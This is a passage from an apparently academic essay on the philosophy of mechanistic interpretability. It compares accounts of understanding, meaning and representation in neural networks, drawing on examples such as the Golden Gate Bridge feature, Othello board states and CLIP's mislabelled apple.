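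Engineers can test some of these choices. Suppose they train a chess program to imitate the winners of recorded games. The log entries "goal: win" and "goal: play what a winner would play" predict the same move in most positions. They predict different moves where even strong players usually overlook the winning move, because only the first goal gives the program a reason to find it. No test can separate two descriptions that always apply together, as "water" and "H2O" do, so the person writing the log has to choose between them.

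### Understanding by degrees

Beckmann and Queloz also require intermediate states to have meaning before we say that a model understands something, but they allow for degrees of understanding. In their scheme, a model has conceptual understanding if it has a feature that unites different appearances of one thing. It understands the state of the world if it connects features into facts, for example by linking Michael Jordan to basketball. It has principled understanding if it replaces many memorised facts with a compact circuit, as the network that adds modulo 113 did.

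The Golden Gate Bridge feature illustrates what Beckmann and Queloz require at the first level. It made a model describe itself as the bridge. It is also active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and it reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present. Beckmann and Queloz think the effect on the output comes first, because a model learns during training to distinguish inputs only where this improves its predictions. That is plausible for distinctions that training creates, but untrained networks also represent different inputs differently.

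Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, also treats understanding as a matter of degree. To understand something, a system needs an internal model that captures real regularities, has stable links to the thing it models, and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn argues that networks often meet this standard, but that their internal variables don't match the natural variables of the subject. So a log in English might be only a rough translation of what the network has learned.

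Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the conjecture is true. They start from the idea that a network generalises by using regularities in its training data, which make shorter descriptions possible. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions.

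This makes it likely that a short description exists, but doesn't guarantee that anyone would understand it. As Boge feared, a network might depend on a quantity that nobody has named. Ayonrinde has separately proposed teaching people concepts that machines have learned. That could help, but people would have to learn the concepts before they could understand the explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the ideal explanation of a network as computations over representations, so they want the intermediate steps to have meaning. However, their measure of faithfulness doesn't check that meaning, since an explanation that attached the wrong words to the right activations would score just as well. Harding's conditions, which they adopt separately, tie the words to inputs and outputs.

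### Functions first, meanings if needed

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there is more than one correct way to divide a network into parts. A biologist can treat a neuron as something that fires, or study the membrane channels that make it fire, and neither description is the only correct one. They think researchers should choose how to divide a network according to what they want to predict, explain or control. The parts they choose explain something only once experiments have shown how those parts affect the output.

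On this account, how much meaning we need depends on the question. We can stop a model from writing about bridges by suppressing a direction in its activations, without deciding what that direction represents. Detecting lies requires more interpretation, because lying usually involves saying something one doesn't believe. Williams and colleagues describe early probes for truth that often picked up features merely correlated with truth in their training data. Marks and Tegmark later changed activations along a direction and made models treat false statements as true. This is better evidence of a belief-like state, because the label now predicts the effect of an intervention as well as a correlation.

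Choosing parts to suit the researcher's purpose works well for descriptions at different levels, such as neurons and membrane channels. It helps less with the 45,543 interpretations of the small exclusive-or network, because many of them are conflicting accounts at the same level, so two researchers with the same purpose could still disagree about what a unit computes.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, ask for even less meaning. They want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by dividing a behaviour into smaller functions, finding the parts that perform them, and testing the account by intervening or by rebuilding the mechanism. They add that the resulting explanation need not use concepts. Intermediate meaning is therefore useful but not essential, and a part matters for its role in producing the output. They also accept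 that the relevance of a part depends on what somebody wants to know, which is close to Searle's view that functions depend on our interests.

Yet one of their own examples shows how useful meaning can be. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, identified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. Researchers then found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake. If we leave out what these units respond to, we can still say that they caused the wrong answer, but not why a written word had the same effect as a picture.

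### Networks without representations

Other critics want to stop describing networks in terms of representations. Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, point out that the programmer of a traditional computer decides what its symbols stand for. In a neural network, people assign symbols only to the inputs and outputs, and the network learns to solve its task anyway. The three conclude that a philosophical picture of the mind, rather than any technical requirement, leads researchers to find representations in the hidden layers. They would rather describe networks with concepts drawn from conscious experience, and they note that people can't observe the workings of many of their own mental processes either.

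This claim comes close to the endpoints-only view, because it implies that there is meaning only where people assign it. It is also stronger than Searle's claim that meaningful inputs and outputs don't show that there is meaning between them.

The argument is right that nobody assigns meanings to hidden units, but this would show that they have none only if all meaning had to be assigned. Nobody assigned a meaning to the nerve signal from the inner ear, yet the eye muscles use the information it carries about the head. Representation in this weaker sense doesn't depend on a programmer's decision.

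Beckmann and colleagues consider one technical reason for talking about representations, which is that engineers often take a network's activations for an image and reuse them in another task. The critics reply that these activations belong to one image and not to a general property, and that nobody can perfectly recover the image from them. Neither reply works against the Othello experiment, where the state for a black disc on a certain square applies across many games, and changing it changes the network's moves as one would expect from the label.

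They could answer, correctly, that this still doesn't show that the network represents a world outside itself. A defender of the endpoints-only view could also say that the label only describes inputs, because the network now plays as it would have after a different sequence of moves. This reply works for any board that some legal sequence can produce. But if researchers created a board that no legal game reaches, and the network still chose moves that suited it, there would be no such sequence, and the simplest explanation would have to say which discs the network's internal state encoded on which squares.

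Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, uses Searle's Chinese room to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, so we can't judge it by inputs and outputs alone. Grzankowski thinks the room lacks sensitivity to meaning. People who give meaning only to inputs and outputs can agree that the process matters, but if they treat every step as mere mechanism, they can't tell whether a language model lacks that sensitivity too.
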